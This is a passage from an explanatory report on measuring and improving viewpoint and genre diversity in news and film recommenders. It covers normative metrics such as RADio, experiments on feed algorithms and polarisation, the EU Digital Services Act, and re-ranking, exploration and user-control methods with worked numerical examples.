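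General measures such as intra-list distance can't express these differences. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) calls them descriptive, because they show how varied a list is without reference to any purpose. Normative measures compare the list with a social goal. *Recommenders with a mission* (2020) proposes five of these, and Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2022), in *RADio*, gave them a common mathematical form:

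- Calibration compares the list with the reader's history.
- Fragmentation compares one reader's list with other readers' lists.
- Activation compares the emotional tone of the list with that of all the available articles.
- Representation compares the viewpoints in the list with those in all the available articles.
- Alternative voices compares how often people from minority groups appear in the list and in all the available articles.

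RADio uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure the difference between two mixes. If q(v) is the share of the list with viewpoint v, and p(v) is that viewpoint's share in whatever the list is compared with, then

divergence = ½ Σ p(v) log₂ [p(v) ÷ m(v)] + ½ Σ q(v) log₂ [q(v) ÷ m(v)], where m(v) = [p(v) + q(v)] ÷ 2

The result is 0 if the two mixes are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Unlike the calibration gap for films, it stays finite when a list leaves out a viewpoint, so it needs no adjustment.

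Suppose each of the twelve stories on the news page presents the views of government parties, opposition parties, or outside groups with no seats in parliament. A reader's history is 75% government, 25% opposition and 0% outside groups, while the site's coverage as a whole is 50%, 33% and 17%. The table shows how far four possible lists are from three targets. All four lists could have identical topic variety, with two stories on each of the six topics.

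| Stories in the list (government, opposition, outside) | Divergence from reader's history | Divergence from site's coverage | Divergence from equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 3, 0 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| 6, 4, 2 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 3, 3, 6 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

When the target is the site's coverage, the two halves of the formula for the list with nine government stories are 0.035 and 0.071, which add up to about 0.11. That list is acceptable under the liberal theory if the reader chose freely. The 6-4-2 list suits the participatory theory if the site's coverage reflects society. Equal shares fit the deliberative theory, and a critical theorist might choose the last list.

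RADio also accounts for the order of the stories, because people are less likely to see items further down. If the 6-4-2 list puts all the government stories at the top and the outside groups at the bottom, the discount used in nDCG gives the three kinds of story 65%, 24% and 11% of the weight. The divergence from the site's coverage then rises from 0 to 0.02.

*Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) notes that the scores are not inherently good or bad. It also defines alternative voices differently, by comparing how a recommended list frames issues with how the articles in the reader's history framed them. Two scores with the same name may therefore not be comparable.

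*D-RDW* (2025) counts a large divergence from the available articles as a success, because parties and emotional tones are unevenly represented in its dataset. In the table, however, the list that repeats the reader's own habits diverges most from the site's coverage, at 0.11, slightly more than the list that gives outside groups half the space. A developer who aimed only for a large divergence could therefore pick the narrowest list by mistake.

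Another weakness of Representation is that it takes the newsroom's output as given. If the site never reports on tenants' groups, a list that leaves them out gets a perfect score.

### Who chooses the norm

One objection to setting a target mix of viewpoints is that someone must decide which viewpoints count, how to label the articles and whether a small party deserves a tenth of the space or a third. Readers may reasonably resent a company or a ministry making those decisions. Giving opposing views equal space can also do harm when the dispute is about a fact. A page that gave equal space to the claims that vaccines do and don't cause autism would misinform readers about the evidence.

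The usual reply is that a system without an explicit norm still has an implicit one. A recommender trained for accuracy takes past clicks as its target, but its recommendations don't match them. By Steck's arithmetic, if the system knew only the reader's 75/25 split, its most accurate list would be twelve government stories. That list diverges from the reader's history by 0.14, more than the 0.11 for the list that follows the site's coverage.

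That reply shows that no target is neutral, but some are still easier to defend than others. Past clicks are at least the reader's own, even if earlier recommendations influenced them, while the other targets rest on someone else's idea of what people ought to read. It also matters who that someone is. Newspaper editors have always chosen what goes on the front page, and readers who dislike their choices can buy another paper. A platform that most of a country uses for news has far more power over opinion, which is what worries liberals in Helberger's account. In either case, publishing the target lets people dispute it.

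### Turning a feed's ranking off and on

Experiments on whether narrow lists damage politics measure at least three things, and one can change without the others. Exposure is what people see. Attitudes are what they think about an issue such as gun control. Hostility is how they feel about supporters of the other party, which researchers call affective polarisation and often measure with a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

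The largest experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, when academics worked with Meta, which owns both. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) studied more than 20,000 people on each platform and gave some of them a chronological feed for three months. The political content of their feeds changed substantially and they used the platforms less, but their attitudes and hostility showed no detectable change. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) studied 23,377 Facebook users and cut content from like-minded sources by about a third for some of them. None of eight measures of attitudes, including hostility, changed measurably.

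Bagchi and colleagues (2024) disputed the interpretation of the chronological-feed result in *Science*. They argued that Meta's emergency changes to its ranking around the election had reduced the amount of unreliable news in ordinary feeds, including those of the comparison group. Random assignment still makes the comparison fair for those months, but the result is weaker evidence about the algorithm Meta used the rest of the time.

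Turning a ranking off is also different from turning it on. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that tested both without the platform's cooperation. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned American users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About three-quarters of the 4,965 people who completed the study had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand.

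The table gives the effects in standard deviations. Every figure in the middle column is statistically significant except the 0.00 for partisanship and hostility. No figure in the last column is statistically significant.

| Outcome | Turning the algorithm on | Turning it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
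| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and hostility | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Of the people who switched to the algorithmic feed, 25.2% thought the investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. These shifts are small but real, and people's feelings about the other party did not change.

Gauthier and colleagues used a browser extension to record what each feed contained. Posts from news organisations appeared 58% less often in the algorithmic feed, and posts from political activists appeared 27% more often. Conservative posts were about 20% more common there, and liberal posts about 3% more common. People who switched to the algorithm were also more likely to follow conservative activists. Someone who later turns the algorithm off still follows those accounts and sees their posts, which could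 explain why turning it off had no effect. This could also help explain the null results at Meta, where users had already used the algorithm for years.

This explanation isn't certain, because the two halves of the experiment involved different people. Users who had chosen the chronological feed tended to be older and better educated, and read more hard news. Adjusting for these differences didn't change the result, but people who choose to turn off an algorithm may also differ in ways the researchers couldn't observe. The result for turning the algorithm on comes from only about 1,200 people.

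The exposure data also don't fit the usual picture of a filter bubble. Conservative posts made up 5.4% of the political content in Democrats' chronological feeds and 9.3% in their algorithmic feeds, so the algorithm showed them slightly more of the other side. Among Republicans and independents, the share rose from 52.4% to 54.2%, and the change in attitudes seems to have come mainly from this group. A measure of viewpoint variety would have counted the change in Democrats' feeds as an improvement, without showing that the algorithm moved both groups' feeds toward conservative content.

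### Slanted recommendations and hostile posts

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) varied only the political mix of the recommendations, whereas turning a whole algorithm on or off changes many things at once. They built a copy of YouTube's interface, filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage, and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total.

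In three of the experiments, participants watched an opening video and then chose up to four more, each from a set of four recommendations. In the balanced version, two recommendations took the same side as the video the participant had just watched and two took the other side. In the slanted version, the split was three to one. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average.

The slant changed what people watched but hardly changed their attitudes. It raised the liberal share of the videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered it by 12 points for conservatives. On an attitude scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the only significant effects were in one of the minimum wage experiments, where the slanted version made conservatives 0.03 more conservative and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative. The experiments were large enough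 to detect average effects of 0.02 to 0.04. The researchers also found no consistent effect on hostility.

This is good evidence against the claim that YouTube radicalises people in large numbers within a few videos. It is weaker evidence about filter bubbles, because people's viewing differed so little between the two versions. Over four choices, a difference of 6 to 12 points means that people with slanted recommendations watched, on average, between a quarter and half of one extra video from their own side, and few people would change their minds about the minimum wage after so little extra viewing.

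The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole", the idea that recommendations become steadily more extreme. Participants watched a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became more so. This treatment was stronger but less realistic, since nobody could choose what to watch. It too had no detectable polarising effect. When Liu and colleagues checked YouTube's actual recommendations on these issues, they found that extreme videos led to recommendations for slightly more moderate ones.

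Hostility does respond when the change to the feed targets it directly. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues reordered real users' feeds on X during the 2024 US election campaign for *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), which *Science* published in 2025. A language model scored each political post on eight signs of contempt for opponents or for democracy, such as support for political violence, and a post with at least four counted as hostile. About a tenth of the posts in participants' feeds met that threshold.

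The experiment lasted ten days, the first three without any changes, and 1,256 people completed it. In one trial, a browser extension moved hostile posts far down the feed, which cut people's exposure to them by 91%. In the other, it inserted extra hostile posts, which raised exposure by 23%. Participants with fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and those with more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Both effects are uncertain, with 95% intervals from nearly 0 to between 4 and 5 degrees.

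Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of these shifts to about three years of change in American partisan feeling. The national trend lasted, but nobody knows whether these shifts did, because the final survey came the day after the experiment ended. Anger and sadness also changed while people were scrolling, but not in the final survey. The researchers detected no change in likes, reposts or time on X, though a larger study might have found a small one.

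The treatment targeted the tone of posts and did not account for the balance between left and right. A service could therefore make its users less hostile without showing them more varied views. It could also show them more of the other side and make them more hostile, if most of those posts are abusive. Similarly, in Milli and colleagues' Twitter study, the timeline built from users' stated preferences was less hostile but possibly more one-sided.

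### What short experiments cannot exclude

The sessions in Liu and colleagues' experiments were long by the standards of their field. The researchers reviewed similar studies published over ten years in *PNAS* and found a median exposure of 101 seconds. But the fear is that filter bubbles change people over years of use. If recommendations moved someone by 0.001 a week on the 0-to-1 attitude scale, an experiment of this size could not detect the change after one session or even ten. After a year, the shift would be about 0.05, as large as the biggest significant effect of slanted recommendations on attitudes in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

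A small average effect can also hide a large effect on a few people. Suppose slanted recommendations move 1% of viewers by 0.5, halfway across the scale, and have no effect on anyone else. The average shift is 0.005, a quarter of the smallest effect the experiments could reliably detect. On a platform with two billion users, 1% is 20 million people. Stray and colleagues consider both slow accumulation and rare large effects as possible explanations for why media seem to matter a great deal overall although single exposures do so little.

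However long they last, experiments that assign individual users to different rankings also can't measure how publishers and politicians adapt to what the ranking rewards. If it rewards outrage, they will write angrier posts. Both the treatment group and the control group will see those posts, so comparing the groups can't detect the effect they share. To measure it, researchers would have to compare whole countries or regions with different rankings, which platforms rarely allow.

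A null result after a few weeks is a reason to expect small average effects over that period, on the platform and issues the researchers tested. The limits of such a study are not evidence that the effects it could have missed exist.

### AI answers in a newspaper's search

News sites have begun adding AI-written answers to their search pages, which could narrow people's reading by giving everyone the same summary. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment that The Washington Post ran for 38 days in October and November 2024. Of the 37,561 readers who used the site's search, 26,639 saw ordinary results. The other 10,922 also saw an AI answer above the results, with links to up to five of the Post's articles. The researchers sorted the articles into 58 topics and counted both the articles readers opened and the AI answers they saw.

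| Measure | Ordinary search | With AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of topics per reader | 4.58 | 5.55 |
| Share of reading on the ten most popular topics | 40.7% | 36.7% |
| Items per reader on widely read topics | 0.68 | 1.14 |
| Items per reader on other topics | 0.69 | 1.34 |

The effective number of topics is a version of entropy. Someone who reads equally about four topics scores 4, and their score falls if they read mostly about one of them.

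Readers with AI answers therefore read about a wider range of topics and also had more reading in common. Both were possible because total consumption rose by 82%. The amount they read on the 14 most widely read topics rose by 69%, but its share of the total fell from about 50% to 46%.

Almost all of this depends on counting an AI answer as something the reader consumed. When Lee and colleagues included answers, widely read topics reached 55.4% of readers in the AI group, compared with 36.9% in the ordinary search group. When they counted only opened articles, the figure for the AI group was 35.1%, slightly lower than for ordinary search. The variety of topics among the articles each reader opened didn't differ significantly between the groups, although those articles shifted towards less popular topics. In this report's terms, the AI answers clearly widened exposure, but the evidence that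 they widened what people read is much weaker.

The researchers' measure may also exaggerate how broad the answers were. They gave each answer the average topic mix of the articles it cited, so an answer that linked to five articles on five topics counted as covering all five equally, even if its text drew mainly on one. The results held up when they measured the content of answers in other ways.

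The proportion of readers who got AI answers varied from day to day, and the groups differed slightly before their first search, but adjusting for this barely changed the estimates. The study also measured topics and not viewpoints, which is a more important limit for judging a filter bubble. An answer that summarises five articles about immigration could leave out one side of the argument without affecting any figure in the table. The experiment compared two kinds of search, where readers say what they want, so it has little bearing on a personalised home page.

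### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act, passed in 2022, gives evaluators some of the access and authority they need. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year, these companies must assess whether their services pose serious risks, including to elections, public debate and media pluralism, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. They must also pay for a yearly independent audit and give approved researchers access to data. They have to explain the main factors behind their recommendations and offer at least one version of each recommender that isn't based on profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour.

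The Act doesn't specify a target mix of viewpoints for a feed, a measure of variety such as RADio, or how large a change in attitudes or hostility counts as a serious risk. Platforms and their auditors have to make those choices, and two of them could reach opposite verdicts on the same feed if they assume different theories of democracy.

The Act also doesn't say what a feed without profiling should contain. A platform could rank posts by date or by overall popularity. A popularity ranking might show everyone the same few viewpoints, which would reduce fragmentation but worsen representation. The Act doesn't make the feed without profiling the default, so people have to find the option and use it. Even if they do, the experiment on X suggests that turning off personalised ranking may not undo its earlier effects within seven weeks.

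A newspaper that recommends only its own articles isn't an online platform under the Act, so these duties don't apply to it. Its editors can choose which of Helberger's models to follow.

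## How to widen a list and what it costs

Suppose a service has tested list A (ten romances) and found that many viewers with a 70/30 history still want action films. It can reorder its lists to match each viewer's history, learn a better target mix, or reserve places for films it knows little about. It can also limit personalisation by rule, or let viewers adjust their own lists. All of these methods replace films the system ranks highly with films it ranks lower, so accuracy on a held-out test usually falls. The size of the drop depends on the method and how strongly the service applies it.

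### Re-ranking towards the viewer's history

Re-ranking leaves the prediction software alone and reorders its output. In *Calibrated Recommendations*, Steck starts with the relevance scores that a recommender has already given to its candidate films, and looks for the list with the highest value of

value of a list = (1 − λ) × total relevance score − λ × calibration gap

The calibration gap measures how far the list's genre mix is from that of the viewer's history. The weight λ runs from 0, where the original list is unchanged, to 1, where relevance has no effect.

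There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten films from 100 candidates, so a service can't compare them all. Steck uses a greedy procedure that fills the list one place at a time, trying every remaining candidate and keeping the one that gives the list the highest value. For ten films from 100 candidates, that takes 955 checks. The result may not be the best possible list, but Steck shows that the procedure makes the same choices as a greedy procedure for a closely related objective, and those choices always achieve at least 63% of the best possible value for that related objective.

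The table shows the procedure for the 70/30 viewer with λ set to 0.99. Each romance has a relevance score of 0.7 and each action film has a score of 0.3, as in Steck's thought experiment.

| Place | Gap if the next film is a romance | Gap if it is an action film | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.134 | 2.865 | Romance |
| 2 | 1.134 | 0.081 | Action |
| 3 | 0.002 | 0.274 | Romance |
| 4 | 0.006 | 0.081 | Romance |
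| 5 | 0.028 | 0.021 | Action |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.081 | Romance |
| 7 | 0.000 | 0.034 | Romance |
| 8 | 0.006 | 0.012 | Romance |
| 9 | 0.016 | 0.002 | Action |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.021 | Romance |

The result is list B, with seven romances and three action films. The procedure balances the list at every step, so two of the action films are in the first five places, where a viewer who doesn't scroll will see them.

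Lower weights produce lists between A and B. In this example, the best list has no action films if λ is below 0.29, one if it is between 0.29 and 0.77, two if it is between 0.77 and 0.94, and three above that. Each action film lowers the expected matches by 0.4, but the first reduces the gap by 0.98 and the third by only 0.03. A service could get most of the improvement by including one action film, which would lose 6% of list A's expected matches. These thresholds depend on the scale of the relevance scores, so a weight that suits one recommender may be far too high or too low for another.

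Steck tested the method on MovieLens data covering about 140,000 users and 21,000 films, counting ratings of four stars or more as plays. Recall is the share of hidden plays that appear in the list.

| λ | Recall, 10 films | Gap, 10 films | Recall, 50 films | Gap, 50 films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.209 | 0.677 | 0.464 | 0.185 |
| 0.2 | 0.209 | 0.465 | 0.464 | 0.171 |
| 0.5 | 0.199 | 0.274 | 0.464 | 0.141 |
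| 0.8 | 0.170 | 0.128 | 0.463 | 0.092 |
| 0.95 | 0.121 | 0.065 | 0.453 | 0.037 |
| 0.99 | 0.090 | 0.054 | 0.417 | 0.009 |

For lists of ten, a weight of 0.2 reduced the gap by 31% with no measurable loss of recall. A weight of 0.5 reduced the gap by 60% and lowered recall by about 5%. A weight of 0.99 lowered recall by 57%, and the gap was only slightly smaller than at 0.95. Lists of fifty had room for small interests, so even a weight of 0.95 lowered their recall only a little.

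Steck suggests using a low weight at the top of the list and raising it further down. That protects recall in the first few places, but it moves the smaller interests to where fewer people will see them. A service whose screen fits only five films would gain little from it.

These losses come from a held-out test on an incomplete record, so real viewers might lose less than the figures suggest, or more if the extra action films are poor. Steck's experiment involved no live users, so it can't show which is true.

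The amount of accuracy lost also depends on how the service defines an interest. Genre labels can be missing or inconsistent, and they may not describe why someone likes a film. Kaya and Bridge (2019), in *A Comparison of Calibrated and Intent-Aware Recommendations*, divided each user's history into groups of items that attract similar users. They compared re-ranking by these groups with re-ranking by labels, on film and music data. The methods based on groups had the highest precision and were also better calibrated than the original recommendations. A service that loses too much accuracy through calibration should check its categories before abandoning the method.

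### Adding genres the viewer has never tried

The same procedure can bring in new genres by re-ranking towards Steck's other target, which blends the viewer's history with a general mix. In the earlier ten-genre example, that target gave 2% to each of the eight genres the 70/30 viewer had never tried.

The 2% shares add up to 16%, which suggests one or two unfamiliar films in a list of ten. But the calibration gap penalises missing genres heavily, so the list with the smallest gap has three unfamiliar films, five romances and two action films. It has 4.1 expected genre matches, compared with 5.8 for list B. Treating all untried genres as a single category with a 16% share reduces the unfamiliar films to two. Checking the finished lists as well as the percentages would therefore help anyone using the blended target. Steck left the blend out of the MovieLens experiments, so the recall figures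 above don't include any loss from blending.

### Learning the target from context

Calibration to history also assumes that a viewer wants the same mix all the time. The 70/30 viewer may have watched all 30 action films on Friday nights. List B would then offer three unwanted films on most evenings and seven on Fridays.

Spotify has tried to solve this problem on its home page, where rows of music and podcasts share limited space. Feijer, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits*, kept Steck's re-ranking objective but had the system learn the target instead of taking it from the user's history. A contextual bandit is an algorithm that chooses among options according to the situation and observes only the result of its choice. Here the options are different mixes of music and podcasts. A neural network estimates how likely the user is to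 play something under each mix, using information such as past listening, device, time of day and day of the week.

The system usually picks the mix with the best estimate, but 1.5% of the time it tries another one to gather data. The researchers first chose these trial mixes at random, which often produced pages too far from people's tastes. Trying mixes close to each user's 90-day history gave better training data.

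In a live test, the share of podcast recommendations that led to a play was 36.6% higher with the system than with calibration to 90 days of history. The same rate for all recommendations was 3.93% higher, and total listening time on the platform was 1.28% higher. Spotify adopted the system in March 2025.

This is good evidence that average past behaviour is a poor target when what people want varies with the situation. An offline comparison supports this. The bandit was 7.2% more accurate than 90-day calibration, but only 2.8% more accurate than a system with one fixed mix of content. The fixed mix apparently did better than calibrating to people's own histories, although the fixed-mix system also built its pages differently.

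The result is weaker evidence that users saw more variety. A podcast row can get more plays per appearance if the system shows it to fewer, better-chosen people. Feijer and colleagues report higher podcast consumption, but not how varied each person's page was. They also acknowledge that the system optimises short-term engagement. It counts any play as a full success, whether the user enjoys a new podcast or regrets playing it.

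### Exploration

A recommender can't learn whether the 70/30 viewer likes documentaries without showing them some. Exploration means recommending items whose appeal is uncertain, partly to find out how people react. *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (2025) distinguishes exploring to improve the system's predictions, which researchers expect to make recommendations worse for users in the short term, from exploring to help users discover new interests. A service can also explore to give new or little-known items a chance to reach an audience.

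Exploration can fail by stopping too early. Suppose a viewer would come to enjoy documentaries and plays one in ten of those they are shown. After ten documentaries, there is still a 35% chance that they haven't played any, and a system that stops there would wrongly conclude that the viewer isn't interested. Showing 30 documentaries reduces that chance to 4%, but each one takes the place of a film the viewer is more likely to want.

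The benefits may also not show up in an ordinary experiment. If half of a service's users help it discover good new videos, the other half will soon get those videos too, and comparing the groups will show only the drawbacks. Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, solved this on a short-video platform with billions of users by splitting the catalogue as well as the users, so that, for example, 5% of users could explore only their own 5% of the videos.

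One group's feed reserved places for new and little-watched videos. Once a video passed a set number of positive reactions, it lost its reserved place and competed normally. Over three months, about 50% more videos became successful in this group than in the comparison group, whether success was defined as 10,000 further positive reactions or ten million.

To find out whether a larger supply of successful videos matters to users, Su and colleagues ran the opposite experiment, hiding a random part of the catalogue from some users for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the loss grew over time. They infer that enlarging the supply would increase satisfaction, though they concede that the benefit may level off. They measured satisfaction with a model that predicts survey answers, so the result depends on how accurate those predictions are.

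They also tested a method that explores throughout the ranking. The system estimates the chance that the user will finish each video and how uncertain that estimate is, then ranks the videos by a random draw from each one's plausible values. If one video has an estimate of 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and another has an estimate of 0.27 with a standard deviation of 0.10, the second would rank higher about 38% of the time. Over six weeks, the number of topics on which each user reacted positively to something rose by 1.25%, and the number of satisfied daily users also rose.

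A large platform can widen its lists with little loss of engagement. *Online Matching* (2023), which describes another Google system, reports that exploring millions of recent videos reduced overall engagement by only 0.05%, but warns that showing people too many low-quality videos can badly harm their experience.

These experiments are good evidence that the benefits of exploration can outweigh its losses across a platform, but they don't show that exploration would widen list A. The system with reserved places picked new videos that resembled what each user had already watched. It would probably give the 70/30 viewer an unfamiliar romance as the extra film. To find out whether the viewer likes documentaries, the service has to reserve a place for documentaries.

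### Capping personalisation

A service or regulator can also limit how much recommendations differ from one user to another. *Disincentivizing Polarization in Social Networks* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2023) studies such limits in a mathematical model of a platform that learns what each user likes and tries to maximise its total reward. Without a limit, this platform would eventually show each user only their favourite category.

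Their first rule keeps each user's mix of genres within a fixed distance of the average mix. For example, a platform might have 80 users who like only romance and 20 who like only action. If no genre's share of a user's list may differ from its average share by more than 20 percentage points, the platform does best by giving the romance fans nothing but romance. It meets the limit by filling 75% of the action fans' lists with romance, so only the minority gets recommendations it doesn't like.

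The revised rule sets a minimum instead:

share of a category shown to a user ≥ γ × average share of that category across all users

If γ is 0, the rule has no effect, and if γ is 1, everyone must get the same mix. The table compares the two rules for the same 100 people.

| Rule | Wanted films in romance fans' lists | Wanted films in action fans' lists | Average for all users |
|---|---|---|---|
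| No limit | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Within 20 points of the average mix | 100% | 25% | 85% |
| Minimum share, γ = 0.5 | 90% | 60% | 84% |

The total loss is almost the same under both rules, but the revised one spreads it over both groups. The minority still loses more, because romance fans are more numerous and raise the average share of romance. An advantage of the rule is that nobody has to decide in advance how much of each category people need. If no one gets a category, its average is zero, so its minimum is also zero.

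Borgs and colleagues also propose charging the platform a penalty for falling below the minimum instead of forbidding it. An auditor could calculate the penalty from records of what users saw, without access to the algorithm.

Using preferences from 58 MovieLens users, they found that their penalty version only slightly reduced users' total benefit. That isn't surprising, because they measured preference by each user's average rating for a genre. Someone who gives romances an average of 4 stars and thrillers 3.5 would lose only 12.5% of their benefit if all their recommendations changed from romances to thrillers. People mostly rate films they chose to watch, so the average is weak evidence of how they would react to thrillers they hadn't chosen.

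The rule also misses narrowness that all users share. If a service sends list A to everyone, each user's mix equals the average and the service complies fully. Because the rule treats all categories alike, it could also require a social network to show everyone some material from a group of trolls, a problem Borgs and colleagues leave open.

### Letting users decide

A service could ask people how much variety they want, whereas all the methods so far require it to guess or to impose an amount. Sun, Akella and colleagues interviewed 17 active MovieLens users for *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders* (2023). Of the 16 who discussed whether the site had pigeonholed them, 12 felt that it had at some point, but six of the ten who expressed an attitude to this were neutral. Some found a short, narrow list an efficient way to choose a film.

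The researchers then added a row of broader recommendations to the home page and gave some users a slider with five levels of diversity. They report that access to broader recommendations improved engagement and general satisfaction. The slider returned to its middle setting at each login, so a viewer who always wanted narrow lists had to move it every time.

Written instructions make it easier to ask for something specific. *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported in October that Facebook users could now add or remove interests through a chatbot prompt. Meta says that recommendations can change within the same session, but that it combines the instructions with its existing signals about the user, according to *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026).

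Trattner, who studies news recommenders, asks what should happen when an instruction conflicts with what the person does next. Someone whose friend is being tested for a serious illness may read about the illness for two weeks, then ask for no more articles on the subject, but still open one. If the system treats the request as just another signal, later clicks can gradually cancel it.

The same could happen to the 70/30 viewer. Suppose they ask for fewer romances, and the service responds by ignoring 40 of the 70 romance plays, which leaves 30 plays of each genre. If a partner then uses the account to watch eight romances and two action films a month, romance will be back up to 64% of the record after five months, even though nobody withdrew the request.

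Trattner argues that an explicit pause or removal should last for its stated period unless the user changes it, while a softer request to "show less" can adapt to behaviour. Platforms should also let people suspend one interest without losing the rest, and explain what will replace it. Instructions can be mistaken, since people sometimes ask for films they never watch. But if a viewer's behaviour conflicts with an instruction, the service can ask about it, and it can still show romances when the viewer searches for them. Following the instruction in the meantime does little harm.

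The best evidence on whether user control widens what people see is Liu, Shivaram and colleagues' study of news readers, which they ran between September and December 2021 and published in 2024. They randomly divided 102 American adults into two groups of 51. Everyone voted up or down on 30 political articles in a session of about an hour, and the system retrained after each vote. One group could only vote, while the other could also move sliders showing the political stance and amount of coverage the system had inferred for each of 11 topics.

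The researchers scored articles from −2 (extreme liberal) to +2 (extreme conservative) and measured the 200 that the system ranked highest for each reader. Extremeness is the average distance of those articles' scores from 0. Diversity is the entropy of their distribution across the five political positions, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Change during the session | Votes only | Votes and sliders |
|---|---|---|
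| Extremeness, all readers | −0.08 | −0.20 |
| Extremeness, readers who started with the least extreme lists | −0.12 | +0.15 |
| Diversity, all readers | −0.16 | −0.17 |

With sliders, readers who started with moderately or very extreme lists made them much less extreme, by 0.43 and 0.40 points respectively. Those who started near the centre made theirs more extreme. Diversity fell by almost the same amount in both groups. Extremity and diversity can fall together because replacing a mix of left, right and centrist articles with centrist ones makes a list both less extreme and less varied.

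The sliders therefore helped readers get a different list, but not a more diverse one. Readers who had them also enjoyed the system less, perhaps because it took more effort to use. The differences between subgroups are tentative because each subgroup had only about 17 people per version, and none of the differences in extremeness passes the stricter statistical threshold the researchers used to account for testing four measures.

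Readers in the votes-only group generally agreed that they had seen diverse views, but many changed their minds after seeing a chart of the articles' political positions. A service could offer such a chart even to people who never use the controls. Trattner points out that a service with better controls still needs a good default, because many people never open the settings.

### Choosing the weight

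A service that re-ranks has to choose the weight λ. Offline tests can narrow the options. In Steck's results for lists of ten, weights of 0.95 and above reduced recall so much for so little extra calibration that few services would want to try them on live users. Offline tests can't show which of the remaining weights people prefer, so the service also needs an online test.

Before the test begins, the service should decide how much accuracy it is willing to lose, how much diversity it wants to gain, and how it will measure satisfaction. Otherwise, it could pick whichever measure favours the version it already likes. For example, it might require that viewers play at least 95% as many of the recommended films as before, that the average calibration gap falls by at least half, and that ratings of the whole list rise by at least 0.1 on a five-point scale. Some invented results show how these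 rules would work:

| λ | Recommended films played | Calibration gap | Whole-list rating | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1% | −31% | +0.03 | Reject: too little change |
| 0.5 | −3% | −60% | +0.12 | Adopt |
| 0.8 | −9% | −81% | +0.15 | Reject: too costly |

The version with a weight of 0.8 has the highest rating, and a service that prioritised satisfaction over plays could reasonably have set a looser limit and chosen this version. Setting the limits requires a judgement about what matters, which the data can't supply.

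If ratings vary between viewers with a standard deviation of 1, the service needs about 1,600 ratings per group for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.1. Testing three weights at once makes it more likely that one wins by chance, so the service should apply a stricter threshold or repeat the test with the version it prefers. If the new version also explores unfamiliar films, the service should split the catalogue as Su and colleagues did, or the test may measure the losses from exploration and miss its benefit.
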